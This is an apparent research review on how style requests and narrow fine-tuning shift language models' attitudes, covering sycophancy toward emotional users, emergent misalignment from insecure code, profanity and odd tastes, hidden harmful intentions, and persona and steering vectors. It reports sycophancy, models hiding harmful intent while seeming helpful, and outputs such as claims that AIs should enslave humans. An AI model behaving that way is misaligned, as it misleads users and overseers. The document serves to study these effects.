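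This shows that a request for humour can greatly change what a model says about itself. But the prompt also mentions role-play, and a model asked to be funny might name Hitler as a joke. The models' other answers did not change consistently, as they should have if the request had made their views more extreme in general. The models were also unusual, and an ordinary chatbot has no such tendency for a request for humour to bring out.

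Other experiments change the model's persona. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas changed models' scores on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social axes, and that the changes were greater in larger models. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), personas changed how much blame models assigned in moral dilemmas, and the persona's political ideology and personality had the strongest effects. A conservative persona implies certain positions, and even a personality description can imply values, so neither study isolates the effect of tone.

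Research on risk has a similar problem. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) asked models investment questions in a neutral, "aggressive" or "cautious" tone, with five phrasings of each tone. Every model became more willing to take risks with the aggressive prompts and less willing with the cautious ones. The study calls these tones, but asking a model to be cautious means asking for the attitude that the test measures.

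Personality descriptions that never mention risk make a fairer test, but the results conflict. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) gave GPT-4o different personalities through prompts and found that more openness went with riskier choices between gambles. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used activation steering on four small models, with vectors built from personality profiles and from general descriptions of risk-takers. They then measured the models' questionnaire answers and their choices in a card-flipping game and a balloon-pumping game.

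The vectors clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases but never clearly changed the choices in the games. Prompts produced a similar pattern. This suggests that a personality setting can make a model describe itself as bold without making it act boldly. GPT-4o may differ because it is larger, or because choosing between two described gambles is closer to answering a questionnaire than playing a game is.

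Some of the best indirect evidence comes from editing, where people often ask for better writing but not different opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models "improve" people's social media posts, including 400 about feminism, and found that the rewrites shifted the opinions expressed. The shifts didn't always match the opinions the models gave when prompted directly. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with extensive AI help often moved from arguing for or against something to a neutral position. "Improve this" is a broader request than "be friendly", but these results show that a request about form can change a text's stance, and that asking the model for its opinion may not reveal the change.

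### When the user's wording changes

Far more research has varied the user's wording. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It used pairs of questions that were identical except for terms associated with opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". It also used questions with loaded premises, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it helps the economy.

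The models tended to move towards the side the wording suggested. The average difference was 0.74 points on a five-point scale for contested terms and 1.14 points for loaded premises. Changing the terms reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

Swapping contested terms changes content as well as tone, because "illegal" makes a claim that "undocumented" doesn't. Premises add even more content. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated different statements about the same issue, so the larger effect may partly reflect agreement with the premise. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, found that rewording a political statement without changing its meaning could also change models' judgments of it, although negations and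 opposites had larger effects.

Information about the user can also change a model's positions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that saying a user was liberal or conservative moved the models towards that ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found only small differences between a default prompt and prompts from a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" who didn't state their politics. Together, these results suggest that models react more to political cues than to other descriptions of the user.

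Alali and colleagues tested whether models changed their positions when given an opposing argument, given arguments for both sides, asked a reversed question, or asked in a relevant language. In 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these methods changed the model's majority stance. An opposing argument changed it in 45 combinations (21%), and reversing the question changed it in 27 (13%). Translating the question changed it in 30 of the 126 combinations where they could use this method (24%). For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's side in the Aegean Islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

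Some of the 98 unstable combinations may be noise, since the models sometimes changed stance between simple paraphrases. None of the methods changed tone, so we can't conclude that a friendly or blunt setting would also leave 55% of positions unchanged. Such a setting would probably change fewer positions than an opposing argument does, because it gives the model no new reason to change sides.

### An emotional user

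Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in emotionally neutral, positive and negative versions. On sensitive topics, 67% of the answers to negative versions took a negative position, compared with 8% for neutral versions and none for positive ones. Bardol concluded that answers on these topics stayed nearly the same, but the data don't support this well.

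The study's prompts differed in the opinion they expressed as well as in tone. For example, the positive version of a question about justice asked whether it was "obvious" that minorities face harsher treatment, while the negative version called the idea "dubious". GPT-4 also answered each version only once and then rated its own answer. The study therefore can't show that emotional tone leaves stance unchanged, or that tone caused the changes it found.

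In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) separated tone from stance more carefully. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess Reddit posts about personal conflicts and unpopular opinions, presenting each post as somebody else's. They then sent the same post as the user's own message. The judge scored only the model's verdict, ignoring politeness and empathy, and its scores agreed well with human labels.

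Models dropped between 27.7% and 46.3% of their critical verdicts on users' actions when they were speaking to the user. In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when the story was about a third person, but when the user was the juror, it said only that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

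Part of that gap could arise because the first prompt requested an evaluation and the second didn't. But neither version addressed to the user requested one, and adding information about the user's emotions made most models withhold more criticism. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of withheld criticism on personal conflicts rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The model often avoided giving a verdict rather than saying that the user was right.

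OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) allows a model to copy a user's tone, but requires its reasoning, coverage and facts to stay neutral. OpenAI's models came close to this standard on neutral and slightly slanted political questions, but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. As in Bardol's study, the charged questions also made claims, such as "Our country is being invaded", so emotion may not have caused the bias.

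### A different position, or the same one put more firmly?

These results may mean that a style setting changes a model's stance, or only how firmly the model states it. The two are easy to confuse. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results, contested terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, but at least 83% of pairs didn't switch sides, so much of the movement was probably between stronger and weaker versions of the same position, or to and from neutrality.

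Chalkidis's results also partly fit the second reading. When generated prompts asked for information about immigration, GPT 5.4 mini had a lean of −0.78 if the user favoured immigration and −0.04 if the user opposed it. The user's slant brought out a leaning in one direction but created almost none in the other. On AI adoption, however, the lean for the same kind of prompt was −1.00 or +0.56 depending on the user's view, so on average the model changed sides.

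A model can also express more or fewer reservations without becoming more partisan. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave models pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness, meaning they treated the two sides about equally well, but Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet in 35%. A candid setting might likewise remove caveats from the arguments for both sides without favoring either.

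Withheld criticism is hard to classify as either a change of tone or a change of position. A model that gives a distressed user sympathy but no verdict might still condemn the same behaviour when asked about a stranger, but its reply to the user no longer takes a position. For someone deciding whether to apologise to a friend, that missing judgement matters more than how the model would have answered elsewhere.

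For ordinary style words in recent large models, the second reading seems more likely, because even politically loaded terms rarely moved the closed models' answers from one side to the other. This is only a guess from indirect evidence, and smaller models may be less stable. An experimenter could test it by asking the same questions many times under a neutral and a candid setting and counting the answers on each side. The following numbers are invented.

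| Setting | For | Neutral | Against | Ratio of for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6 to 1 |
| Candid, more willing to take a side | 78% | 9% | 13% | 6 to 1 |
| Candid, with a different stance | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.25 to 1 |

The model gives fewer neutral answers in both candid cases, but the balance between the sides changes only in the last. That change can be attributed to the candid setting only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the neutral setting, since some answers will differ by chance.

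A second test is to compare the strength of the answers, using some questions on which the model leans left and some on which it leans right. For example, if negative scores mean left and positive scores mean right, the neutral setting might give −0.6 on one question and +0.4 on another. If asking for candour only doubles the firmness of the answers, the scores become −1.2 and +0.8. If it moves the model half a point to the right, they become −0.1 and +0.9. The two results are nearly the same on the second question, but on the first, doubling the firmness moves the score left and the half-point change moves it right.

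## Why would a request for style bring an attitude with it?

At least four explanations could account for these shifts, and more than one may be true:

1. In human writing, styles and attitudes occur together. In a model trained on that writing, a warm tone therefore makes other habits of warm writers more likely too.
2. The style word itself covers a bundle of behaviours. "Friendly" describes how somebody treats people as well as how they sound.
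3. The people who rated answers during training preferred warm answers and agreeable ones, so training strengthened both together.
4. Only the tone changes, and the judge mistakes it for an attitude.

They make different predictions about when a shift should appear.

| Source of the link | Before any training on ratings? | When examples show the style but no prompt names it? | When the scoring ignores tone? |
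|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning of the style word | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human ratings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's mistake | Yes, in the judge's scores | Yes, in the judge's scores | No |

### Style as a clue to the writer

The idea that a model connects the features of a text through its writer goes back at least to 2022. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing in three steps. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, which vary across a population of writers. These lead to an intention I, and the intention leads to a text U:

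(B, D) ~ p(B, D)

I ~ p(I | B, D)

U ~ p(U | I)

A language model's training data contain only texts, whose writers disagree with one another. But each document is usually coherent, so its opening is a clue to what its author believes and wants, and therefore to what comes next. Andreas writes that "a context constrains the beliefs, desires, and intentions of a hypothetical author".

Also in 2022, a writer using the name janus called such models "simulators", comparing them to the laws of physics, which determine how events unfold but are not themselves events. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The new wording had changed the kind of text the model was completing. In a related proposal in 2023, Shanahan and colleagues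 described chatbots as playing a role.

An invented example shows how tone could affect agreement in this way. Suppose 30% of writers are deferential and 70% are frank. Warm wording appears in 60% of the deferential writers' texts and 10% of the frank writers' texts. When somebody makes a false claim, deferential writers endorse it 40% of the time and frank writers 5% of the time. With no information about tone, the chance that a writer endorses the claim is:

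0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%

If the text is warm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that its writer is deferential:

P(deferential | warm) = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

The chance of endorsement then nearly doubles:

P(endorses | warm) = 0.72 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 30.2%

This calculation assumes that tone and endorsement are independent among writers of the same type, so a deferential writer endorses the claim 40% of the time whether or not the text is warm. This may not be true of real writers. If frank people turn warm mainly to soften a correction, a warm tone would be weaker evidence of endorsement, and could even be evidence against it.

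The writers in the example also chose their own tone, whereas a style setting requests one. Suppose an employer tells all of them to write warmly, and warm wording appears in 95% of the deferential writers' texts and 80% of the frank writers'. Because nearly everyone now sounds warm, seeing a warm text raises the chance of endorsement only from 15.5% to 16.8%. So if tone matters only as a clue to the writer, a model that fully accounted for the instruction would barely change its verdicts.

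This might be one reason the warm prompt in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had smaller and less consistent effects than warm training, although training is also a stronger intervention. A model may not fully account for the instruction, since most human texts don't come with the instructions that shaped them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that training can produce an attitude nobody targeted comes from an experiment with computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every training answer contained only code, with a security flaw that no comment disclosed. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model judge scored the answers for harm, and another check removed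 incoherent ones.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans and, in one case, a suggestion that an unhappy spouse hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code didn't produce this broad hostility. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, though it made the model more compliant. In the most informative control, each training example kept the same flawed code, but the user asked for it, for instance for educational purposes, and the effect disappeared. Learning to write flawed code therefore can't explain the hostility, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the cause is the intent the training answers imply.

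They found a similar effect with numbers. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy on 14,927 of the results with the instruction removed. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned copy also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o produced without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

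Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python strings or in JSON, a data format. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that the model has taken on a malicious character, since a malicious person would be malicious in any format. The model may have learned a character that appears mainly in code. That would fit the results, but it leads to less definite predictions than a general change of character.

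Unlike a style setting, these experiments changed the model's weights. According to a referee's report in the article's *Peer Review File*, the effect did not appear with in-context learning, where the examples are only in the prompt. We therefore can't assume that a sentence in a system prompt would have effects as broad as fine-tuning does.

### Does training select a character?

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of person would give the answer the model is trained on. Someone who plants a security flaw without being asked is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't. If the user asked for the flaw, planting it only shows that the person follows instructions. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

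In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning works like the Bayesian calculation above. Each training example raises the weight of the characters who would have written it and lowers the weight of the others. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

A reader commenting on Marks and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if the trained model had stayed harmless, somebody could have said it had correctly learned to imitate a careless programmer.

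A commenter in the thread pointed out that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness. The commenter estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file, which nobody had asked for. The theory also predicts only that malice becomes more common than before, not that it becomes the most likely explanation for bad code.

Repeated flaws also weaken the objection. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a flaw in half of all programs and a malicious one plants a flaw in every program. The malicious programmer is 1,024 times as likely to write ten flawed programs in a row. Even if careless programmers are 100 times as common, whoever wrote those ten programs is about 10 times as likely to be malicious as careless. In Betley and colleagues' data, all 6,000 answers had flaws.

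The reader is still right that predictions made in advance are better evidence than explanations made afterwards. This matters more because of how Marks and colleagues treat awkward evidence. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then immediately contradicted itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a plausible character and failing. They may be right, but if any strange answer can count as a failed portrayal, few answers could refute the theory.

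*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an explanation that doesn't require characters. It reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. This is compatible with the explanation based on characters. General misbehaviour may be easy to learn because pretraining has already linked different kinds of misbehaviour, as it would if some writers in the data displayed several kinds.

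Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a prediction of the character theory. If characters come from pretraining, a base model, which has had no training after pretraining, should already connect small features of a text with its writer's traits. Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and so should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Filters removed answers that looked harmful or contained words like "secret".

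The base version of Olmo then computed the probability of each answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. The score for an answer x was:

log P(x | harmful description) − log P(x | neutral description)

When Amram compared the total scores of 30 answers from each of the two sources, the secretly harmful source had the higher total 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked directly which assistant had written the answers, and the model that had written them did worse than chance.

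This result supports a necessary part of the writer explanation. Bayes' rule uses P(text | writer), and the base model's estimates of it were informative even when the texts looked harmless. However, a model wrote all the texts, so the result doesn't show which styles and attitudes go together in human writing. It also doesn't show what a model goes on to write, only how it scores a text.

Another of Amram's experiments shows that giving a model an attitude can also change its style. When the prompt told Olmo Instruct that it loved owls, but didn't ask it to write in the first person, it used "I" in 56% of its answers to the dilemmas, compared with 4% without that prompt.

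### Training data that differ in manner

Insecure code is harmful in itself, so a better test of style would use training answers that change the manner and keep the content. An informal study, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, comes close. It used a model to add swearing to ordinary answers to requests such as "tell me about" a Wikipedia topic, while keeping the facts. Two models then screened the results for hostility, speculation and other unwanted changes, leaving about 2,000 answers. The study fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on these and another on the ordinary answers.

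The swearing model was often rude and less coherent. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as extreme wealth redistribution. The author read the 75 answers that a model judge scored as most misaligned and found that 10 were clearly malicious and 2 were merely selfish. The model trained on ordinary answers gave no malicious ones.

Much of the apparent misalignment was the judge's mistake, because it gave low scores to answers that contained swearing even when its prompt allowed profanity. But a human who read the answers still found malicious ones, so the judge can't have been the only cause.

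The author, megasilverfist, thought that the answers resembled those of a person who swears a lot, while models trained on insecure code seem "cartoonishly evil". If fine-tuning had only weakened the model's safety training, we might expect the same kind of bad behaviour in both cases. *megasilverfist's shortform* later reported at least two distinct directions of misalignment inside such models. This favours the writer explanation, but megasilverfist knew how the model had been trained when judging what kind of person the answers resembled.

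Companies also train chatbots not to swear, and usually not to insult people. Training a model to swear might undo both kinds of training, even if swearing and hostility were unrelated in the original human texts. Fine-tuning a base model on the same profane answers would help test this.

The study also reports that ordinary chatbots can show misalignment when someone prompts them to swear, without any fine-tuning, but it gives no rates.

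Swearing might also matter only because it is unusual. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes an afternoon's experiment that trained GPT-4.1 nano on 200 harmless but scatological answers. For example, the answer to a question about what one might find on a pavement was "Dog poo". The model later gave a few harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advice to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on normal answers to the same training questions gave fewer harmful answers.

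The scatological answers were also much less probable than the control answers before training. The model's loss was about 6 nats per token on the scatological answers, a typical probability of 0.25% per token, and about 3 nats, or 5%, on the control answers. So the scatological training had to change the model more, and any equally improbable data might have had the same effect.

A reader tried this with mystical answers, such as one describing a farmer who spreads manure as "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". These answers had an even higher initial loss, about 7 nats, but produced less misalignment, so strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. The tests were small and informal, so the evidence is only suggestive.

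### Tastes and old bird names

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters. When asked the questions from the insecure-code research, the model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes expressed just as forcefully had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length.

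This experiment changed more than style, because a taste is an opinion. But liking an ugly building harms nobody, and the training data contained no obviously harmful answers. Woodruff chose these odd tastes because models trained on harmful data had already expressed them. Training on the tastes then led to harmful answers, so the link ran in both directions.

Readers suggested that the model might have learned to give unpopular answers, which are often also harmful. One proposed asking about popular advice that may be bad, such as "follow your passion". A model that had learned to be unpopular would reject it, while one that had learned to be harmful would recommend it. Another reader suggested putting the tastes in a setting where they are normal. For example, praising funeral doom, a slow kind of metal, is ordinary on a doom-metal forum, so it shouldn't suggest the writer wants to provoke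 people.

The clearest case of word choice bringing beliefs with it comes from earlier research, in which training GPT-4.1 to answer with outdated bird names made it respond in other ways like someone from the 19th century. Marks and colleagues mention that it claimed the United States has 38 states. People who used the old names lived when this was true, though the names themselves don't contain that fact.

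Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, made this happen in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They trained it on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an outdated one from an 1838 book. After this training, only 8.1% of the model's answers to general questions from Michael seemed to come from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked the same questions and got names from the same book, but ones still in use. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

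One possible explanation is that, given only the old names, the model could attribute them to the task of naming birds. The modern names ruled this out, leaving Michael as the best predictor of the old ones. If the same holds for style, a model needs contrasting examples to learn what goes with a style. Pretraining data has plenty of these, since it includes both warm and cold answers to similar questions.

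No prompt in this experiment asked for an old-fashioned style, and no rater rewarded one. A model judge decided which answers seemed to come from the 19th century, but it seems unlikely to have mistaken modern answers for old ones only when the user was Michael. So the connection between the bird names and the rest of the persona very probably comes from human writing.

Human patterns are still an incomplete guide to what a model will do. Hunter and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the side effects of fine-tuning and those predicted from human psychology. A model might have learned connections that really exist in its texts but differ from those psychologists find in people, because the texts also include fiction, parody and stories about AI.

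### Could human ratings have made the link?

If training on ratings caused emergent misalignment, it shouldn't occur in base models, which haven't had that training. Betley and colleagues tested this by training the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. It responded to every question with more code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and more often than the version with later training did. These rates are unreliable because it was often hard to tell insecure code from a hostile answer, but training on ratings doesn't seem to be necessary for emergent misalignment.

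In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their later versions. They described a person in the prompt, changed one of 57 attributes, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how the probabilities of two answers changed. After later training, the average size of these effects was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the original, but their direction generally stayed the same.

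For three of the models, they also looked separately at two stages of later training. The first was fine-tuning on example answers, and the second was training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is where a preference for warm and agreeable answers would enter. Multiplying every persona effect by the same number captured most of the change in the second stage. It left 22% to 31% of the error that would have resulted from predicting no change, compared with 63% to 97% in the first stage. So preference training mostly made existing effects uniformly stronger or weaker. If it had created new links between particular traits and answers, we would expect some effects to change more than others.

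The prompts in this study described a person and didn't ask for a style, and all the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A link between warmth and agreement could still be an exception, because people may well give high ratings to answers that are both kind and agreeable, and those ratings could strengthen a link that was weak in human writing.

A weak effect in a base model also wouldn't prove that ratings had created the link. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added material to the pretraining data to give a model a particular set of values. At the end of pretraining, that model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also found evidence inside models that traits form early, since vectors extracted from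 early base models could still steer the finished model.

A researcher could test the ratings explanation directly by having people compare warm and cool answers that either agree with a false claim or correct it. If raters forgive a wrong answer more readily when it is warm, training on their choices would reward warm answers that agree with false claims. The researcher could then train one model on those choices and another on choices that reward accuracy equally whether the answer is warm or cool, and check whether a warm setting still makes the second model more agreeable.

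### Separating the writer from the word

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the style word isn't the only cause, because their training data didn't need to name a style. In an ordinary prompt, the word's meaning is harder to separate from what the word suggests about a writer. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the similarity between two style words usually predicted the direction of a side effect, which fits the idea that "friendly" simply means several things. But the similarity scores come from how people use the words in texts, so they could also reflect which traits people tend to have together.

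One way to separate the effect of the style word from the effect of the styled text is to compare a prompt that names a style with one that only shows it. The first prompt might ask for warmth. In the second, the researcher would leave out any style word, write a warm first sentence of the answer and let the model continue. If only the first prompt makes the model endorse more false claims, the word is probably responsible. If both do, the warm text has an effect of its own. A similar test was planned for the profanity study, with the original model continuing from the first swear word in the profane model's answers.

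A third prompt could ask for surface features that have little to do with attitude, such as contractions and exclamation marks. A fourth could ask for warmth and give the reason that the company requires it of every employee, including those who correct customers all day. If the writer explanation is right, that reason should reduce the effect, as the employer's instruction did in the invented example. If the style word simply means "agree more", the reason shouldn't help much.

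The researcher would need to run all four prompts and a neutral one on both a base model and its later version, and score the answers against a list of known facts so that tone couldn't affect the result. The fourth prompt also needs a control, because mentioning corrections might itself encourage the model to correct people. Running the same sentence without the request for warmth would show how much of the improvement came from mentioning corrections.

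## Do style and attitude share directions inside the model?

Some styles and attitudes seem to share directions, at least in the few models researchers have tested. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity, called directions, that correspond to traits such as "happy" or "sycophantic", then strengthen one while the model writes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, strengthening the directions for happy, loving and calm made the model more sycophantic. This is evidence of a link inside the model, but a prompt that asks for warmth may not work through that link.

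### Turning a trait into a vector

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer reads a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. This list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the way a pair of numbers is a point on a map. A direction in this space is a particular mix of increases and decreases across the 4,096 numbers.

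The idea that a direction can have a meaning is older than chatbots. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the classic example of Word2vec, a model in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced an automated way to find such directions for personality traits, which they called persona vectors. Lambert describes the steps:

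1. A language model turns the name and description of a trait into pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researcher records the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens of each answer.
4. The researcher averages the results for each kind of prompt and subtracts one from the other:

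v = average with the trait − average without it

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at every token as it writes:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (3, 1) in warm answers and (1, 2) in cold ones. Then v would be (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (0, 4) would become (1, 3.5).

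A vector built from two sets of answers includes every average difference between them, even differences unrelated to the trait. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to build a vector for warmth alone. They had other models write 1,000 sets of answers that ranged from very cold to very warm but kept the same facts, advice and degree of agreement. They also tried to equalise length, but word count still predicted which answers were warm, so their vector may partly represent length.

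### Reading a shift before the answer

A persona vector can also work as a gauge. The projection of an activation onto v measures how far it lies in that direction:

projection = (h · v) ÷ ‖v‖

According to Lambert, the projection onto a trait's vector at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show that trait. A developer could therefore add "be friendly" to a system prompt and check whether the projection onto a sycophancy vector rises. A rise would predict more sycophancy without showing what causes it, because the prompt could raise the projection and the sycophancy through separate mechanisms.

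Fine-tuning can also move a model along these vectors. Lambert writes that a developer can counter this by subtracting the vector afterwards, or by adding it during training so that the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data. The developer can also use projections to find individual training examples likely to cause a shift.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied this kind of movement in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, which made it broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code had done in Betley and colleagues' experiments. They then used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each activation down into a few active "features", each with its own direction.

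They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, and steered with each one. The strongest feature responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers. In models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples, the feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the tests found no misaligned answers at that level.

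### One direction for each style

In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) looked for directions that correspond to styles. Their main tests covered eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. For each, they gave a model 10,000 harmless instructions with and without a system prompt requesting the style, and averaged the difference in activations at the final token. The result is the average change that a style prompt causes, so this work is more relevant to style parameters than most steering research.

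Instead of adding the vector while the model writes, they built it into the weights. For a weight matrix W and a direction r of length 1, the edit is:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

This multiplies the component of the matrix's output along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit more than doubled that component.

GPT-4o classified 95% of the edited Llama-3-8B's answers as having the requested style, compared with 99% for an ordinary system prompt. These are Xu and Sheng's own results, although they write that the edit did better than the prompt. The edit also lowered the average quality score to 7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.62 for the prompt and 7.89 for the unmodified model. Across 14 models, the loss was typically under half a point.

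The edited Llama and Qwen models lost no more than 1.2 points on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but 3.4 points on TruthfulQA. Since TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, the drop there might reflect a small change in how the models treat evidence. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes a model more likely to state things confidently without checking them. But they give one score per model, not one per style, so the loss could come from "happy", from "rap" or from general damage to the weights. Editing along a random direction would help to rule out general damage.

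A style vector can also contain an attitude because the prompt used to make it expresses one. In a further test, Xu and Sheng combined "poetic" with "pessimistic", and they prompted for pessimism by telling the model that all efforts are in vain and human existence is meaningless. It would not be surprising if a vector made from that prompt changed what a model says about the future.

### How similar are the directions?

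The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.1 is unlikely to be chance. Moving the activation one unit along one vector also moves it along the other by an amount equal to the cosine.

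*PERSONA* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the two ends of each Big Five trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the vectors for praising the user, agreeing with a user who is right, and agreeing with a user who is wrong.

| Vectors compared | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | *PERSONA* |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | *PERSONA* |
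| Calm and careless | −0.71 | *PERSONA* |
| Agreeing with a right and a wrong user, early layers | about 0.99 | *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* |
| Agreeing with a right and a wrong user, middle layers | below 0.2 | *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* |
| Praise and either kind of agreement | near 0 | *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* |

Lambert describes the Big Five vectors as roughly independent, but these overlaps are large exceptions. "Calm" is partly a manner, while "dependable" describes how somebody treats obligations. *PERSONA* attributes the overlaps to stereotypes in the training data, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. That fits the explanation that models learn from human writing which traits go together.

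By contrast, the vectors for flattery and unwarranted agreement are nearly at right angles, even though both behaviors count as sycophancy. This held across several datasets and model families. A model could therefore have separate controls for sounding complimentary and for agreeing when it shouldn't.

The evidence on warmth is less clear. Ogasawara and colleagues found that their warmth and sycophancy vectors pointed in similar directions in Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. Almost none of the examples fell in the warm but not sycophantic region. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary results from four models with at most 3 billion weights, in which a sycophancy vector aligned most closely with extraversion. This might link an outgoing manner to agreement, but extraversion covers more than manner.

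Some of the overlap may arise because the model is playing a role when researchers extract the vectors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke persona vectors down into features and found that one for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the "evil" and the "hallucinating" vectors. A model told to be evil may write like a stage villain, so the vector would include the theatrical style along with the malice.

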